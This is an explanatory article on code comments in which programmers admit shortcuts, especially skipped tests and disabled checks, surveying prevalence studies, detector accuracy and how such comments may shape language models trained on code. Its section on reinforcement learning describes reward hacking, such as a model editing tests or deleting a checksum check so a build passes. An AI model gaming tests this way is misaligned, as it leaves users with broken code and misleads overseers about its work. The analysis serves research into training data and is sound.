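# Code comments that admit a skipped check, and what language models learn from them

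## What is a self-admitted shortcut, and what does its comment record?

Self-admitted technical debt is a shortcut in a computer program that the programmer acknowledges in writing, usually in a comment next to the code. A comment is a line of ordinary language that the computer skips when it runs the program, written for people who read the code. Programmers tend to open these admissions with tags, most often TODO, FIXME and HACK, and many code editors collect the tagged lines into a to-do list. Software engineers have studied these comments for more than a decade because they show where a program's own programmers think it is weak. The comments now also matter because large language models, the systems behind AI coding assistants, learn to program largely from public code, which contains both the shortcuts and the admissions.

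### Debt and its admission

The metaphor of debt is older than the study of comments. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an experience report on software for managing short-term securities, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-version code to borrowing money. Cunningham argued that a little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite. Until then, the team pays interest through the extra time everyone spends on code that is not quite right. Such code may work and satisfy the customer, but too much of it makes the program impossible to master. Later writers broadened the term. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that programmers take on debt in many ways besides first versions, and for reasons that are not all bad. Technical debt now means a solution known or found to be inferior, which saves work at first but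 adds work later.

The words "known or found" matter because programmers often incur debt without noticing. Self-admitted technical debt, or SATD, is the part that a developer notices and acknowledges in writing. Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry*, examined one large company and found most admissions in the issue tracker (the shared list of bugs and tasks), followed by code comments and then commit messages (the notes that developers attach to each change). They also explain why such admissions are useful, with an example from the diagram editor ArgoUML, where a developer noted that a class only partially supported Undo. No tool that analyses source code could work that out, because the code doesn't show what the developer had meant to build.

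Potdar and Shihab (2014) named the phenomenon in *An Exploratory Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. They extracted 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects, the programming environment Eclipse, the operating system Chromium OS, the Apache HTTP Server and ArgoUML. They read the comments by hand and identified 62 recurring patterns that signal an admission. Some are tags such as "hack" and "fixme", and others are expressions of doubt such as "probably a bug", "this isn't very solid" and "hope everything will work". Using these patterns, they found admitted debt in 2.4% to 31% of files.

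That range counts files, so a file with one admission has the same weight as a file with twenty. The patterns also come from the same four projects, and Sierra, Shihab and Kamei (2019) warn in *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* that the patterns may not carry over well to other software.

Potdar and Shihab also looked for the causes of admitted debt. More experienced developers introduced most of it, and its amount did not correlate with time pressure or code complexity. One possible explanation is that a developer has to know the better solution to admit a shortcut. Experienced developers may take more shortcuts, or they may recognise and record more of the ones they take, and a count of comments cannot show which. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Sridharan, Robredo and colleagues (2025) linked over 225,000 admissions in Java projects to the surrounding code. The admissions cluster inside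 the working code, near definitions, conditionals and error handling, and the researchers interpret them as signs of awareness rather than neglect. This is plausible, but studying only admitted shortcuts nearly guarantees that result, since nobody can admit a shortcut without noticing it.

### Five types of admitted debt

The usual classification comes from Maldonado and Shihab's *Detecting and quantifying different types of self-admitted technical Debt* (2015). They read 33,093 comments from five open-source projects and judged that 2,457 of them admitted debt. They started from an existing list of thirteen kinds of technical debt and found five of them in the comments. Sierra and colleagues give a real example of each of the five.

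| Type | What is wrong | Real comment | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The code breaks principles of good structure | "TODO: really should be a separate class" | ArgoUML |
| Requirement | A function, class or program is incomplete | "TODO no methods yet for getClassname" | Apache Ant |
| Defect | The code has a known bug that nobody has fixed | "Bug in the above method" | Apache JMeter |
| Test | Tests are missing or need improvement | "TODO enable some proper tests!!" | Apache JMeter |
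| Documentation | Explanations are missing or inadequate | "FIXME This function needs documentation" | Columba |

Design debt accounted for 42% to 84% of the admissions and requirement debt for 5% to 45%, while the other three types together made up less than 10%. The division in the table is not fixed. *Multi-Artifact Analysis of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) reports that recent researchers have converged on four types, which combine code and design debt and no longer include defect debt as a separate category.

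### Checks, and shortcuts around them

The five types sort shortcuts by what is wrong with the code, and none is specific to shortcuts that disable a check. A check is anything that can reject code or data. Checks include automated tests, assertions (statements that stop a program when a required condition fails), input validation, security controls, and warnings from a compiler or a linter (a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns). An *admitted bypass* is a shortcut that disables, skips or weakens a check, with a comment in which the programmer acknowledges it. A *silent bypass* is the same shortcut without the comment. Neither term is standard, but the literature has no settled name for either kind of shortcut.

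A check that nobody has built yet differs from one that somebody has bypassed. The JMeter comment in the table could be about either, since "enable" may mean that a developer switched some tests off or that nobody ever wrote proper ones. Admissions of security weaknesses raise the same difficulty. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues, 2024) gives "TODO: Make it thread-safe" as an example of a comment that could guide an attacker. Code is thread-safe if several parts of a program can run it at once without corrupting its data. The developer who writes this comment admits a weakness but has not turned any control off.

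*Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Nakamura, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a clear case from Apache Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets on many machines. A developer wrote "Disabled this test because", explained that the program did not yet clean up after a certain kind of shutdown, and added that it should do so after the completion of YARN-2261, a numbered task. Below this, the developer had commented out the marker that tells the testing tool to run the test, so the test remains in the file but the tool skips it. Nakamura and colleagues classed the comment with those that report defects in the main program, so a comment that admits a skipped check can be in a category that isn't about skipping checks.

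Two other classifications come closer. *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Islam, Opu and colleagues, 2025) has a category called "Skip test", which contains 39 of its 615 admissions. *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (Minn, Tun and colleagues, 2026) covers Dockerfiles, which are instructions for building a packaged environment in which a program runs. One of its categories, with 18 of 870 admissions, is about verifying the integrity of downloaded or copied files.

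### The checksum example

An invented case in the spirit of those Dockerfiles is short enough to examine word by word. A function loads a file and compares it with a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents. If the file has changed by even one byte, the two values will almost certainly differ, and the function stops with an error. The original has three steps: read the file, verify the checksum, return the data. Then a programmer edits it:

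```python
def load_file(path, expected_checksum):
    data = read_bytes(path)
    # HACK: checksum fails on CI, skip for now. TODO: re-enable
    return data
```

CI stands for continuous integration, a server that builds the program and runs its tests whenever a developer submits a change. The programmer has removed the call that verified the checksum, and the build now succeeds. The function will now return a file that is damaged, or that an attacker has replaced, without reporting an error.

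The programmer uses "skip" to record that they left out the check. A reader can confirm only this part of the comment from the file itself, where the function still receives an expected checksum but no longer uses it.

The reason recorded in the comment, "Checksum fails on CI", leaves out why the checksum fails. The server's copy of the file may be damaged, in which case the check was working correctly. The server may instead store line endings differently from the programmer's laptop, or somebody may have updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum. The programmer may not have known which of these it was, and a later reader cannot tell.

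A programmer who tags an edit HACK considers it wrong, or at least worse than a proper repair. "TODO: re-enable" is a promise to undo the edit, and "for now" marks it as temporary without giving a date. Only the file's later history can show whether anyone kept the promise. Potdar and Shihab found that 26.3% to 63.5% of admitted debt was ever removed from the projects they studied.

*Framing* is what the programmer conveys about the shortcut beyond the act itself, such as whether it is temporary, regretted, forced from outside or acceptable. The checksum comment combines the first three. Real admissions often include less framing. In one example from Islam and colleagues, a developer notes that CLDR, a standard database of regional formats, no longer uses complex currency symbols, and adds "Skipping this test." The developer gives the act and a reason without expressing regret or promising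 a fix. The comment "Bug in the above method" contains only a judgement.

### Why the comment resembles a label

In supervised machine learning, a system learns to predict labels from examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph labelled "cat" or an email labelled "spam". The checksum function has roughly this form. The code is the example, and the person who wrote it labelled it HACK.

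Sierra and colleagues describe TEDIOuS, a tool by Zampetti and colleagues that recommends when a programmer should admit design debt. It does not use comments to make a recommendation. Instead, it uses measures of the readability and structure of each method (a named block of code), along with warnings from two code-analysis tools. It learned which of these measurements tend to accompany an admission by training on methods with and without one. On projects it had not trained on, 67% of the methods it flagged carried an admission, and it found 55% of all the methods that did. So admissions correlate, imperfectly, with measurable properties of the code. This result concerns design debt and a small classifier, and is not evidence about bypassed checks or language models.

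The checksum comment also differs from a label because it records a reason and a promise as well as a verdict. Writing one is voluntary, so a function without HACK may be sound or may contain an unmarked bypass, whereas a photograph without the word "cat" in a labelled collection contains no cat.

### How a language model meets such code

A language model's training begins with *pretraining*. Its developers collect a very large body of text, including a lot of public code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. This objective has no separate place for labels,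 so it treats comments and code as the same kind of text. When the checksum function appears in the training text, the model is trained to predict the word HACK from the lines above it, then the excuse, and then the line that returns the unverified data. The objective rewards predicting a shortcut in the same way as predicting a careful solution.

Developers often add a later training stage, *reinforcement learning on tests*. The model writes a solution to a programming task, and an automatic system runs tests on it. If the tests pass, the model earns a reward, and training makes that kind of output more likely. *Reward hacking* is getting the reward without doing the intended task. A model might write code that returns the right answers only for the inputs in the tests, or edit the tests themselves if it has access to them. Deleting the checksum call is also reward hacking if the task was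 to find out why the build fails and the reward depends only on the build succeeding. Comments don't affect the test results, so a bypass admitted in a comment earns the same reward as a silent one, unless the developers add a grader that reads what the model wrote.

A model may therefore encounter the shortcut in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the shortcut appears in text that other people wrote, often with an apology. In reinforcement learning, it may be rewarded with or without the apology. The model could become more likely to skip checks without mentioning it, or it could pick up the phrase "skip for now" as a habit of style and skip no more checks than before. When a model trains on many functions like this one, does it learn to skip checks, to write comments admitting it, or both?

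## How often do these comments admit that a check was bypassed?

What a model learns from these comments depends partly on how many functions like the checksum example it sees in training. Comments that admit technical debt of any kind are common in public code. In *Analyzing the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on the Code Completion Performance*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Witte (2025) ran a detection tool over the Java files of The Heap, a large collection of source code. The tool flagged 914,347 comments in 5,168,193 files, or 1.26 per thousand lines. Models have probably not trained on this collection, because The Heap excludes code that appears in public training sets, but it is the same kind of code.

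Only 8.34% of the files contain any of these comments, and one file contains 2,230. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, estimate that developers admit technical debt in 3.95% of comments in Python projects built around large language models and 4.10% in other machine-learning projects. However, they rejected 166 of the 377 flagged comments that they read by hand.

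### The share that concerns tests

Test debt is the only one of the five standard types of debt that is about checks by definition. Maldonado and Shihab later extended their hand-labelled collection to 62,275 comments from ten Java projects. Developers admit debt in 4,071 of these comments, and 85 of those, about 2.1%, are test debt.

Other collections give quite different shares. Nakamura and colleagues cite a study in which Bavota and Russo manually classified 366 admissions from Apache and Eclipse projects. Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?*, ran a detection tool on eight Java projects. Melin, Eisty and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software*, used a language model to sort comments from nine scientific projects.

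| Comments | Number | Code or design | Requirement | Defect | Test | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache and Eclipse projects | 366 | 42% | 20% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Production code of eight Java projects | 799 | 64.8% | 32.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Nine scientific projects | 18,953 | 68.3% | 15.3% | no such type | 7.2% | 1.1% |

The remaining 8.1% in the scientific projects is "scientific debt", meaning assumptions or inaccuracies that could make the results wrong.

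The 0.4% in the second row is 3 comments out of 799, and it is this low mostly because of the study's design. Yoshimoto and colleagues wanted to know whether a project's tests ever run the code that its developers had flagged. They replaced each comment with a print statement, ran the whole test suite and checked whether the statement had run. This required comments inside working code, so they ignored test files and any comment outside a method body. Developers have little reason to write about missing tests inside a method. The database library Hibernate also supplied 530 of the 799 comments, so the row largely reflects one team's habits.

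In the same nine scientific projects, Melin and colleagues classified 36.5% of admissions in commit messages as test debt (6,709 of 18,357), compared with 7.2% in code comments. This is probably because developers who add or repair a test describe that work in the commit message, while a missing test leaves no obvious line of code to comment on.

Survey data also suggest that developers run into test debt far more often than they mention it in comments. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (2021) reports a survey in which people in the software industry described debt in a real project. Test debt made up 19.94% of the cases, just behind design debt at 21.99%. A model trained mainly on source files gets only what the comments mention.

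### An estimate for The Heap

If 2.1% of the 914,347 comments in The Heap were test debt, the collection would contain about 19,000 test-debt comments. This figure is only illustrative, because it extrapolates from ten projects to more than five million files, and the other shares in the table would give anywhere from 3,400 to 73,000.

Even a correct figure for test debt would not be a count of admitted bypasses, because most test debt consists of missing tests, as may be true of the JMeter comment about enabling "proper tests". The figure also leaves out bypasses of other checks, such as compiler warnings and security controls, which researchers classify as other types of debt, if they classify them at all. Looking at each place where developers bypass checks helps to get closer to the number.

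### Disabled tests

Test files contain much more admitted debt than the label "test debt" covers, because a clumsy workaround in a test file counts as code or design debt. Nakamura and colleagues found 17,766 admissions of debt in 50 Java projects, of which 2,779 (15.6%) were in test files. Test files have fewer admissions than production files partly because projects usually contain less test code. They also have fewer per line, with the median project having 4.1 admissions per 10,000 lines of test code and 10.9 per 10,000 lines of production code.

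They then sorted 430 of the admissions in test files by purpose. The largest group, 120 comments, was about incomplete or unwritten tests. Another 42 were about tests held up by a defect in the main program, and 18 were about tests held up by a missing feature. A further 15 recorded that a test failed in a particular environment or on a particular input. In this last group, according to Nakamura and colleagues, developers often comment out the failing assertion or disable the whole test.

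In ArgoUML, for example, a developer who knew that an assertion would fail commented it out and wrote "TODO: uncomment the following to get the failure" above it. In Apache BookKeeper, a storage system, someone commented out a test below the question "TODO: what is this test?" Nakamura and colleagues put the BookKeeper comment in a different group, for doubts about the design of a test. Disabled tests therefore appear in several groups, and no group's total includes them all.

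Islam and colleagues come closest to such a count. They read 47,994 comments from test files, drawn at random from 1.65 million, and found 39 "Skip test" admissions, or roughly one in 1,200. If the sample is representative, the full set contains about 1,300 admissions of this kind.

Some of these comments plainly describe bypasses, such as "this test has been disabled because of timeout issues". Others are less clear. The comment "Skip, zstd only supported for Avro 1.9+" means that older versions of the Avro data format lack the zstd compression method. The test could not pass on those versions, so skipping it may be correct rather than a shortcut.

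A separate category of 26 "limited tests" includes some checks that developers weakened without switching them off. In Doris, a database, a developer explains that a test of a counting algorithm passed with a billion input numbers but took about five minutes, so the team settled on one million. The test still runs and can still fail, but it no longer covers the scale the algorithm is meant for. Most of the other examples in this category are tests that never covered much, so only some of the 26 would count as bypasses.

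These figures allow a rougher but more relevant estimate for The Heap. If 15.6% of its admissions are in test files, and 6.3% of those (39 of 615) are about skipped tests, it contains about 9,000 admissions of a skipped test, or one for every 570 files. The two percentages come from different projects and methods, so at most the order of magnitude can be trusted. The estimate may also be too low, because Witte's total depends on a detection tool, and Islam and colleagues found that such tools tend to miss comments that use words like "disabled", "deactivated" and "skip" without a TODO. Before running the tool, Witte also discarded commented-out code that lacked a tag such as TODO or FIXME.

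### Silenced warnings

A developer can also bypass a check by telling a tool to stop reporting a problem. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, which scan programs for patterns that often indicate bugs. Developers can silence these tools by listing exceptions in a separate configuration file or by placing an annotation, a note that the tool can read, directly above the code. The configuration files silenced 8,298 patterns across 168 projects, and the annotations silenced 2,943 across 91 projects.

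The annotations have a justification field where the developer can explain the decision. An annotation is close to an admitted bypass if that field gives a reason, and close to a silent one if it doesn't. Exceptions in configuration files are separate from the code they exempt, so a model that reads only the Java file has no sign that anyone silenced a check.

Not all of these suppressions should be counted as bypasses, because tools of this kind raise many false alarms and silencing a false alarm is reasonable. Liargkovas and colleagues cite estimates that between 18% and 86% of all warnings are false alarms. They read 368 configuration entries and 340 annotations to find out why developers had silenced the warnings. Only a minor proportion of the suppressions silenced false alarms, while a significant number added technical debt. So bypasses of this kind are probably common in projects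 that use suppressions, but the researchers found no suppressions in most of the projects they studied.

### Build scripts and container files

A developer can skip a project's entire test suite with one setting in a build script. Java projects also set the list of exceptions for FindBugs in the build file. It is unclear how often developers admit to such settings in a comment. The nearest examples are five comments in test files that Islam and colleagues labelled as build debt. One developer wrote "Continuous build environment doesn't support nonblocking IO", a reason similar to "checksum fails on CI".

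Dockerfiles have been studied a little more, but the results are inconsistent. Minn and colleagues put about 2% of their admissions in a file-integrity category. Nakamura and colleagues cite a smaller study of 382 comments from the Dockerfiles of popular images on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged environments. In that study, Azuma and colleagues found 50 admissions and classed nine of them, or 18%, as test debt. Some of the nine concern downloaded files or hash values that nobody verifies, and others ask for better tests. With only nine cases, a few comments either way would change the percentage considerably. Both studies also mix checks that developers never added with checks they removed.

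### Certificates, permissions and other security checks

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues judged in a 2024 study that 29 of the 4,071 hand-labelled Java comments, or 0.7%, pointed to a security weakness. They combined the comments with admissions from commit messages, issue reports and pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project), 8,812 in all, and searched these for 288 security terms, such as "leak" and "thread-safe". Two of the researchers read the 546 matches and judged that 201 pointed to a security weakness, 123 of them in issue reports.

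None of the 29 is labeled as test debt, so the estimate of 19,000 for The Heap omits security shortcuts. But few of the 201 admissions seem to be about bypassed checks. The most common weaknesses were race conditions, in which parts of a program interfere with each other's data (34 cases), and memory-handling errors (31). Improper input validation accounted for 15, including the comment "TODO: Validate port as numeric".

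The researchers also surveyed 222 developers with open-source experience. Almost 90% said they had written notes about security weaknesses at least rarely, mostly to help colleagues or encourage attention to security. Yet half tended to agree that such notes put software at risk, and many explained that attackers could read them. This gives developers a reason to leave a security bypass unmentioned, or to mention it somewhere other than public code. The survey did not measure how often they do either.

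*Reading Between the Code Lines* (Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used functions written in C and C++. Two researchers read 361 comments that contained security terms and settled on 135 that disclosed a weakness. Their initial agreement was low, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The examples include "TODO: Should check and handle checksum" and a note that the program should find out whether the user had decided to accept a website's faulty security certificate. In both, the developer admits that a check does not exist yet. None of the examples shows a developer turning off a working certificate or permission check.

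### Do the comments match what analysis tools find?

Counting the places where a developer's admission coincides with a warning from an automatic tool is probably not a reliable way to count bypasses, because the two often concern different weaknesses. In their 2026 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran three security tools on the functions with the 135 comments, and the tools flagged 114 of them, or 84%. The researchers then paired the weakness described in each comment with the weakness reported by the tools, which gave 147 distinct pairs. They judged only 6.42% of the pairs to be closely related and 85.71% to be unrelated. In one unrelated pair, the tool reported a mistake in the order of arithmetic or logical operators, while the developer had written about a race condition.

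The 84% is also hard to interpret on its own. One tool accounted for 113 of the 114 flagged functions, and the study has no comparison group of functions without admissions. If that tool flags most C functions, its agreement with the developers means little.

Results for ordinary code quality are similar. Nakamura and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of TODO and FIXME comments with warnings from SonarQube, a widely used code analysis tool. About 36% of the comments were near a warning, and 15% directly addressed one. Melin and colleagues scored comments by how closely their wording resembled terms for urgent work. The scores rose only slightly with the severity of nearby SonarQube warnings (a correlation of 0.16, where 1 is perfect).

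Searching for comments next to warnings also misses successful bypasses, because the tool stops reporting a warning once a developer silences it. Still, the low overlap shows that the comments contain information a tool cannot recover from the code, so a model may be able to learn something from them that it could not learn from the code alone.

### What a direct count would need

There seems to be no published count of admitted bypasses. The closest figure is the 39 skipped tests, which cover one kind of check in one programming language. A proper count would have to start from the code, because a search of comments would miss the bypasses that developers didn't admit. Researchers would look for disabled tests, commented-out assertions, suppression annotations, and settings that turn off certificate checks or skip tests during a build. They would then read the surrounding lines to see whether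 the developer had acknowledged the bypass.

They would also need each file's history. Only an earlier version can show whether somebody removed a check or nobody ever wrote one. The examples from JMeter and the security studies show how often the comment leaves this unclear.

In the original sample drawn by Islam and colleagues, 409 of the 1,024 admissions came from a single project that generates code from templates. They excluded the project so that it would not distort their results, which was sensible for a study of how developers write. But copies generated from templates matter in a study of training data, because a model is trained on each one unless the people who assemble the data remove duplicates.

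The most useful figures would be the share of bypasses that have an admission beside them and the share of such admissions that have a real bypass beside them. If developers admit nearly all their bypasses, a model has good evidence that admissions and bypasses go together. If they admit only one in ten, most of the skipped checks in the model's training data look like ordinary code. The estimates for The Heap cannot distinguish between these cases because they do not include unadmitted bypasses.

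## How reliable are the comments as labels?

Nobody can say directly how reliable a HACK comment is as a label without a count of both admitted and silent bypasses. Researchers have mostly measured an earlier step, how well a program can distinguish comments that admit debt from a project's other comments. That step also matters, because anyone who wants to find, remove or relabel such comments in millions of training files needs a program to do it.

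### How detectors work

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, the hand-labelled Java collection that Maldonado and Shihab began. *Binary and multi-class classification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Arcelli Fontana, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2025) describes how its creators built it. They started with about 259,000 comments, used five rules to discard those that could not be admissions, and read the remaining 62,275. Developers admitted debt in only 6.5% of these. To test a detector, researchers train it on some of the labelled comments and compare its output on the others with the human labels. *Precision* is the share of flagged comments that the human readers also considered admissions. *Recall* is the share of human-labelled admissions that the detector flags.

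The simplest detectors search for tags such as TODO or for a longer list of phrases, such as Potdar and Shihab's 62 patterns. They miss any admission that a developer words differently. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt and comments' polarity*, Cassee, Zampetti and colleagues (2022) reproduce such an admission from the build tool Apache Ant. A developer noted that a comparison "doesn't work" because different compression engines may produce different bytes, warned of false errors, and commented out the assertion that compared the two files. The comment admits a bypass much like the one in the checksum example, but it contains no TODO, FIXME or HACK.

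Huang, Shihab and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying self-admitted technical debt in open source projects using text mining*, wanted to replace the manual inspection that most earlier work relied on. In text mining, a program removes very common words and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "skipping" and "skipped" count as the same word. It then turns each comment into a list of numbers, one per word. A common weighting, TF-IDF, gives a word a high number if it is frequent in that comment and rare in others. A classifier then learns from labelled comments which words tend to signal an admission. DebtHunter, the best-known detector of this kind, classifies comments in two phases, which its 2021 paper describes as a way to separate the types of debt.

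Unlike classifiers that only count words, neural networks take word order into account, either by processing short runs of words or by processing the comment from one end to the other. The newest detectors use transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to relate each word to every other word in the comment. Their developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on labelled comments. Arcelli Fontana and colleagues built a detector, SALA, by fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-2 on 80% of the benchmark.

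Sutoyo and Capiluppi's review, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt Detection Approaches* (2023), collected the scores of all these methods. They have since extended it to 74 studies. The table gives typical values from the 54 studies that reported precision, recall or a combination of the two.

| Method | Precision, finding admissions | Recall, finding admissions | Precision, sorting by type | Recall, sorting by type |
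|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and tags | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Text mining with classical machine learning | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Other neural networks | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Transformers | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

A decade of work has improved recall much more than precision. Keywords remain useful where they apply, and some detectors combine them with machine learning. According to *Identifying Self-Admitted Technical Debts with Jitterbug* (2021), Jitterbug first accepts the "easy to find" admissions by pattern, with close to 100% precision, and then uses machine learning.

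Sorting admissions by type is harder than finding them, and picking out admitted bypasses requires a similar kind of sorting. Giving classifiers the code as well as the comment may help. In *Detection of Technical Debt in Java Source Code*, Le Hai, Bui and colleagues (2024) collected comments and the code they belong to from 974 Java projects. Classifiers predicted the type of debt significantly better when given both.

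All the scores in the table come from tests that drew the training and test comments from the same projects. Sutoyo and Capiluppi warn that such tests may overstate how well a detector works elsewhere. In *Data Balancing Improves Self-Admitted Technical Debt Detection* (2021), the best classical method improved the combined score by 10% within projects but fell 9% short across projects. A single detector's results also vary between projects. SALA's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.45 on Apache Ant and 1.00 on the database client SQuirreL.

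### What happens when the label is rare

Yoshimoto and colleagues used DebtHunter and quote its published precision of 97.2% and recall of 96.7%. These scores are far above the values in the table because they average the results for admissions and ordinary comments, weighted by the size of each class. Ordinary comments make up more than 93% of the benchmark, so the averages mostly reflect performance on them. A program that never flagged anything would have a weighted recall of about 93%.

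Arcelli Fontana, one of DebtHunter's creators, and colleagues reran the tool and reported results for each class separately. The test set contained 12,455 comments, including 837 admissions. For admissions, precision was 82.4% and recall 75.0%, so DebtHunter found about 628 of them and wrongly flagged about 134 of the 11,618 ordinary comments, a false-positive rate of 1.15%.

Yoshimoto and colleagues also checked the tool by hand. In three projects outside its training data, 10 of 129 flagged comments were not admissions, all of them configuration notes in Dubbo, a framework for connecting services. Later they read 649 cases in which a developer had deleted a flagged comment and added a test in the same change, and discarded 127 (20%) as false positives. This rate is close to the 18% implied by the recomputed precision. Neither check measured recall, since the researchers read only comments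 that the tool had flagged.

A false-positive rate of about 1% is tolerable when one comment in fifteen is an admission. It is a serious problem for a rare kind of comment. If *p* is the share of comments of the wanted kind, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *r p* / (*r p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

Suppose admissions of skipped checks make up 0.1% of all comments, which is close to the one in 1,200 that Islam and colleagues found in test files. A set of 100,000 comments would then contain 100 real cases and 99,900 others. The table shows what the same detectors would produce if they had the same recall and false-positive rate on this rarer kind of comment.

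| Scores used | False-positive rate | Real cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebtHunter, published average | 0.20% | 97 | 200 | 33% |
| DebtHunter, admissions only | 1.15% | 75 | 1,150 | 6% |
| SALA, admissions only | 0.65% | 91 | 650 | 12% |

Even at the published average, two out of three flagged comments would be false alarms. With the recomputed scores, about 94 in 100 would be, so a collection of "admitted bypasses" built this way would consist almost entirely of other comments. Nobody has measured whether a detector for skipped checks would have these error rates. A researcher could also require a word such as "skip" or "disabled", which would probably remove most false alarms but would lose the Apache Ant comment.

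Few other detectors can be checked this way. Arcelli Fontana and colleagues wanted to compare SALA with six earlier detectors but could rerun only two, because the creators of the others had not released what was needed. In *Development and Adoption of SATD Detection Tools*, Sutoyo and Capiluppi (2024) found that 60 of 68 papers on detection offered no tool. The other eight described seven tools, three of them accessible. In the extended review, four of eight tools are available.

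### When the admission does not fit the code

The benchmark labels record how people judged the comments, so even a perfect score would show only that a developer wrote an admission. The code may no longer have the fault, for any of several reasons.

Comments go out of date when developers change code and forget to update them, as Le Hai and colleagues point out. If someone restores the checksum call but leaves the HACK line in place, careful code is labeled as a shortcut. Conversely, in some of the deletions that Yoshimoto and colleagues read, the comment was gone but the debt was unresolved. Neither group reports how often admissions remain after the problem is fixed, so the size of this error is unknown.

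Some comments are in the wrong place. In the database library Hibernate, a developer wrote "FIXME pass the Index Entity JoinColumns" directly above an `if` statement, but the note is about a loop inside it. A human reader can work this out, but a program that treats the next statement as the shortcut would label the wrong one. Yoshimoto and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced comments with print statements. They automatically replaced 675 of 799 comments, but had to find a suitable line by hand for another 109. Some of those 109 were misplaced, and others stood where a print statement would have broken the syntax, so at most about 14% of the 799 were misplaced in this way.

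They left out the remaining 15, mostly because the comment was inside code that a developer had commented out. Ten of these were among the 21 admissions in Dubbo, so nearly half of the labels there seem to describe code that no longer runs.

When a comment admits that a check was deleted, there is no faulty line for it to label, because the fault is the missing check. In the checksum function, the line below the comment only returns the data, and nothing is wrong with it.

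Many TODO comments describe planned work without identifying a fault. Sutoyo and Capiluppi list this as a recurring difficulty in the field, since developers also use TODO and FIXME for simple reminders. Le Hai and colleagues give "TODO(lwhite): Better tests" as an example of testing debt, but it does not specify what the present tests fail to cover. Yoshimoto and colleagues found a comment in the Java library Commons Lang about possibly changing a method that returns nothing so that it returns a value. DebtHunter classified the comment as design debt, although the method may do exactly what its developers intended.

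That comment also occurs 18 times in one file, word for word, and accounts for most of the 28 admissions in the library. Cassee and colleagues found that 782 of the 4,071 admissions in the benchmark, or 19%, repeat the text of another. The share ranges from 27% of requirement debt to 6% of test debt (5 of 85). A repeated comment can be true everywhere it appears, as may well be the case in Commons Lang. But if a developer copies a method with its HACK line and then repairs the copy, the copied comment may remain as a false label.

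Repetition also affects the detectors' scores. Arcelli Fontana and colleagues divided all 4,071 admissions, including repeats, between training and testing. Some test comments are therefore probably identical to training comments, and a detector can label those correctly by memorization.

### Shortcuts that nobody admitted

The lack of an admission is an even less reliable label than an admission. One reason is that the detector, DebtHunter, misses a quarter of the admissions in the benchmark. A better detector would miss fewer, but Le Hai and colleagues observe that no detector that relies on text can find debt that nobody has reported.

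There seems to be no estimate of how many shortcuts developers take without admitting them in a comment. Le Hai and colleagues set out to detect technical debt in the code itself, but they used admissions to decide which code to collect. Their data therefore contain the kinds of shortcut that developers mention, and can't be used to estimate how many others there are.

TEDIOuS, a tool that recommends when a programmer should admit design debt, addresses this question most closely. It had a recall of 55% and a precision of 67%, so for every 100 methods with an admission, it flagged 55 of them and about 27 methods without one. The evaluation counted those 27 as errors because they had no admission, although some may contain debt that a developer should have admitted. There could also be more than 27 methods with unadmitted debt, because the tool learned from examples in which every method without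 an admission counted as clean. It would tend to miss a kind of shortcut that developers rarely mention.

Researchers do not have an independent measure of debt to check the comments against. *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (2021) compares tools that look for debt in the code. Each tool has its own definition of code that is "not quite right", and they report different results even for the same kind of fault, such as groups of files that depend on each other in a circle. The researchers concluded that measures based on code structure alone do not pinpoint the debt that causes extra changes and bugs, and recommended using the history of changes as well. Bypassed checks should be easier to count than design debt, because people can agree on whether a test is disabled.

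Shortcuts that no code comment admits may be common. Cassee and colleagues surveyed 46 open-source developers, and half of them thought it better to discuss this kind of technical debt in an issue tracker than in the source code. If a developer admits a shortcut only in the issue tracker, the source file looks the same as if they had said nothing.

What a model learns from the labels depends on which shortcuts developers leave unadmitted. Suppose they admit a fixed share *c* of their shortcuts, regardless of kind. The chance that a piece of code has an admission is then *c* times the chance that it is a shortcut. If *c* is 0.1, code that is certainly a shortcut has a comment one time in ten, and a classifier that treats unmarked code as clean will rate it 90% likely to be sound. These ratings are far too favourable, but they are still lower for risky code than for safe code.

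The ranking also fails if developers admit some kinds of shortcut more often than others. They may leave a disabled certificate check unmarked because a comment could alert attackers, but readily apologise for a clumsy loop. A classifier trained on their comments could then rate the loop as more dangerous than the disabled check.

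## How do developers frame the shortcut, and is it as temporary as they say?

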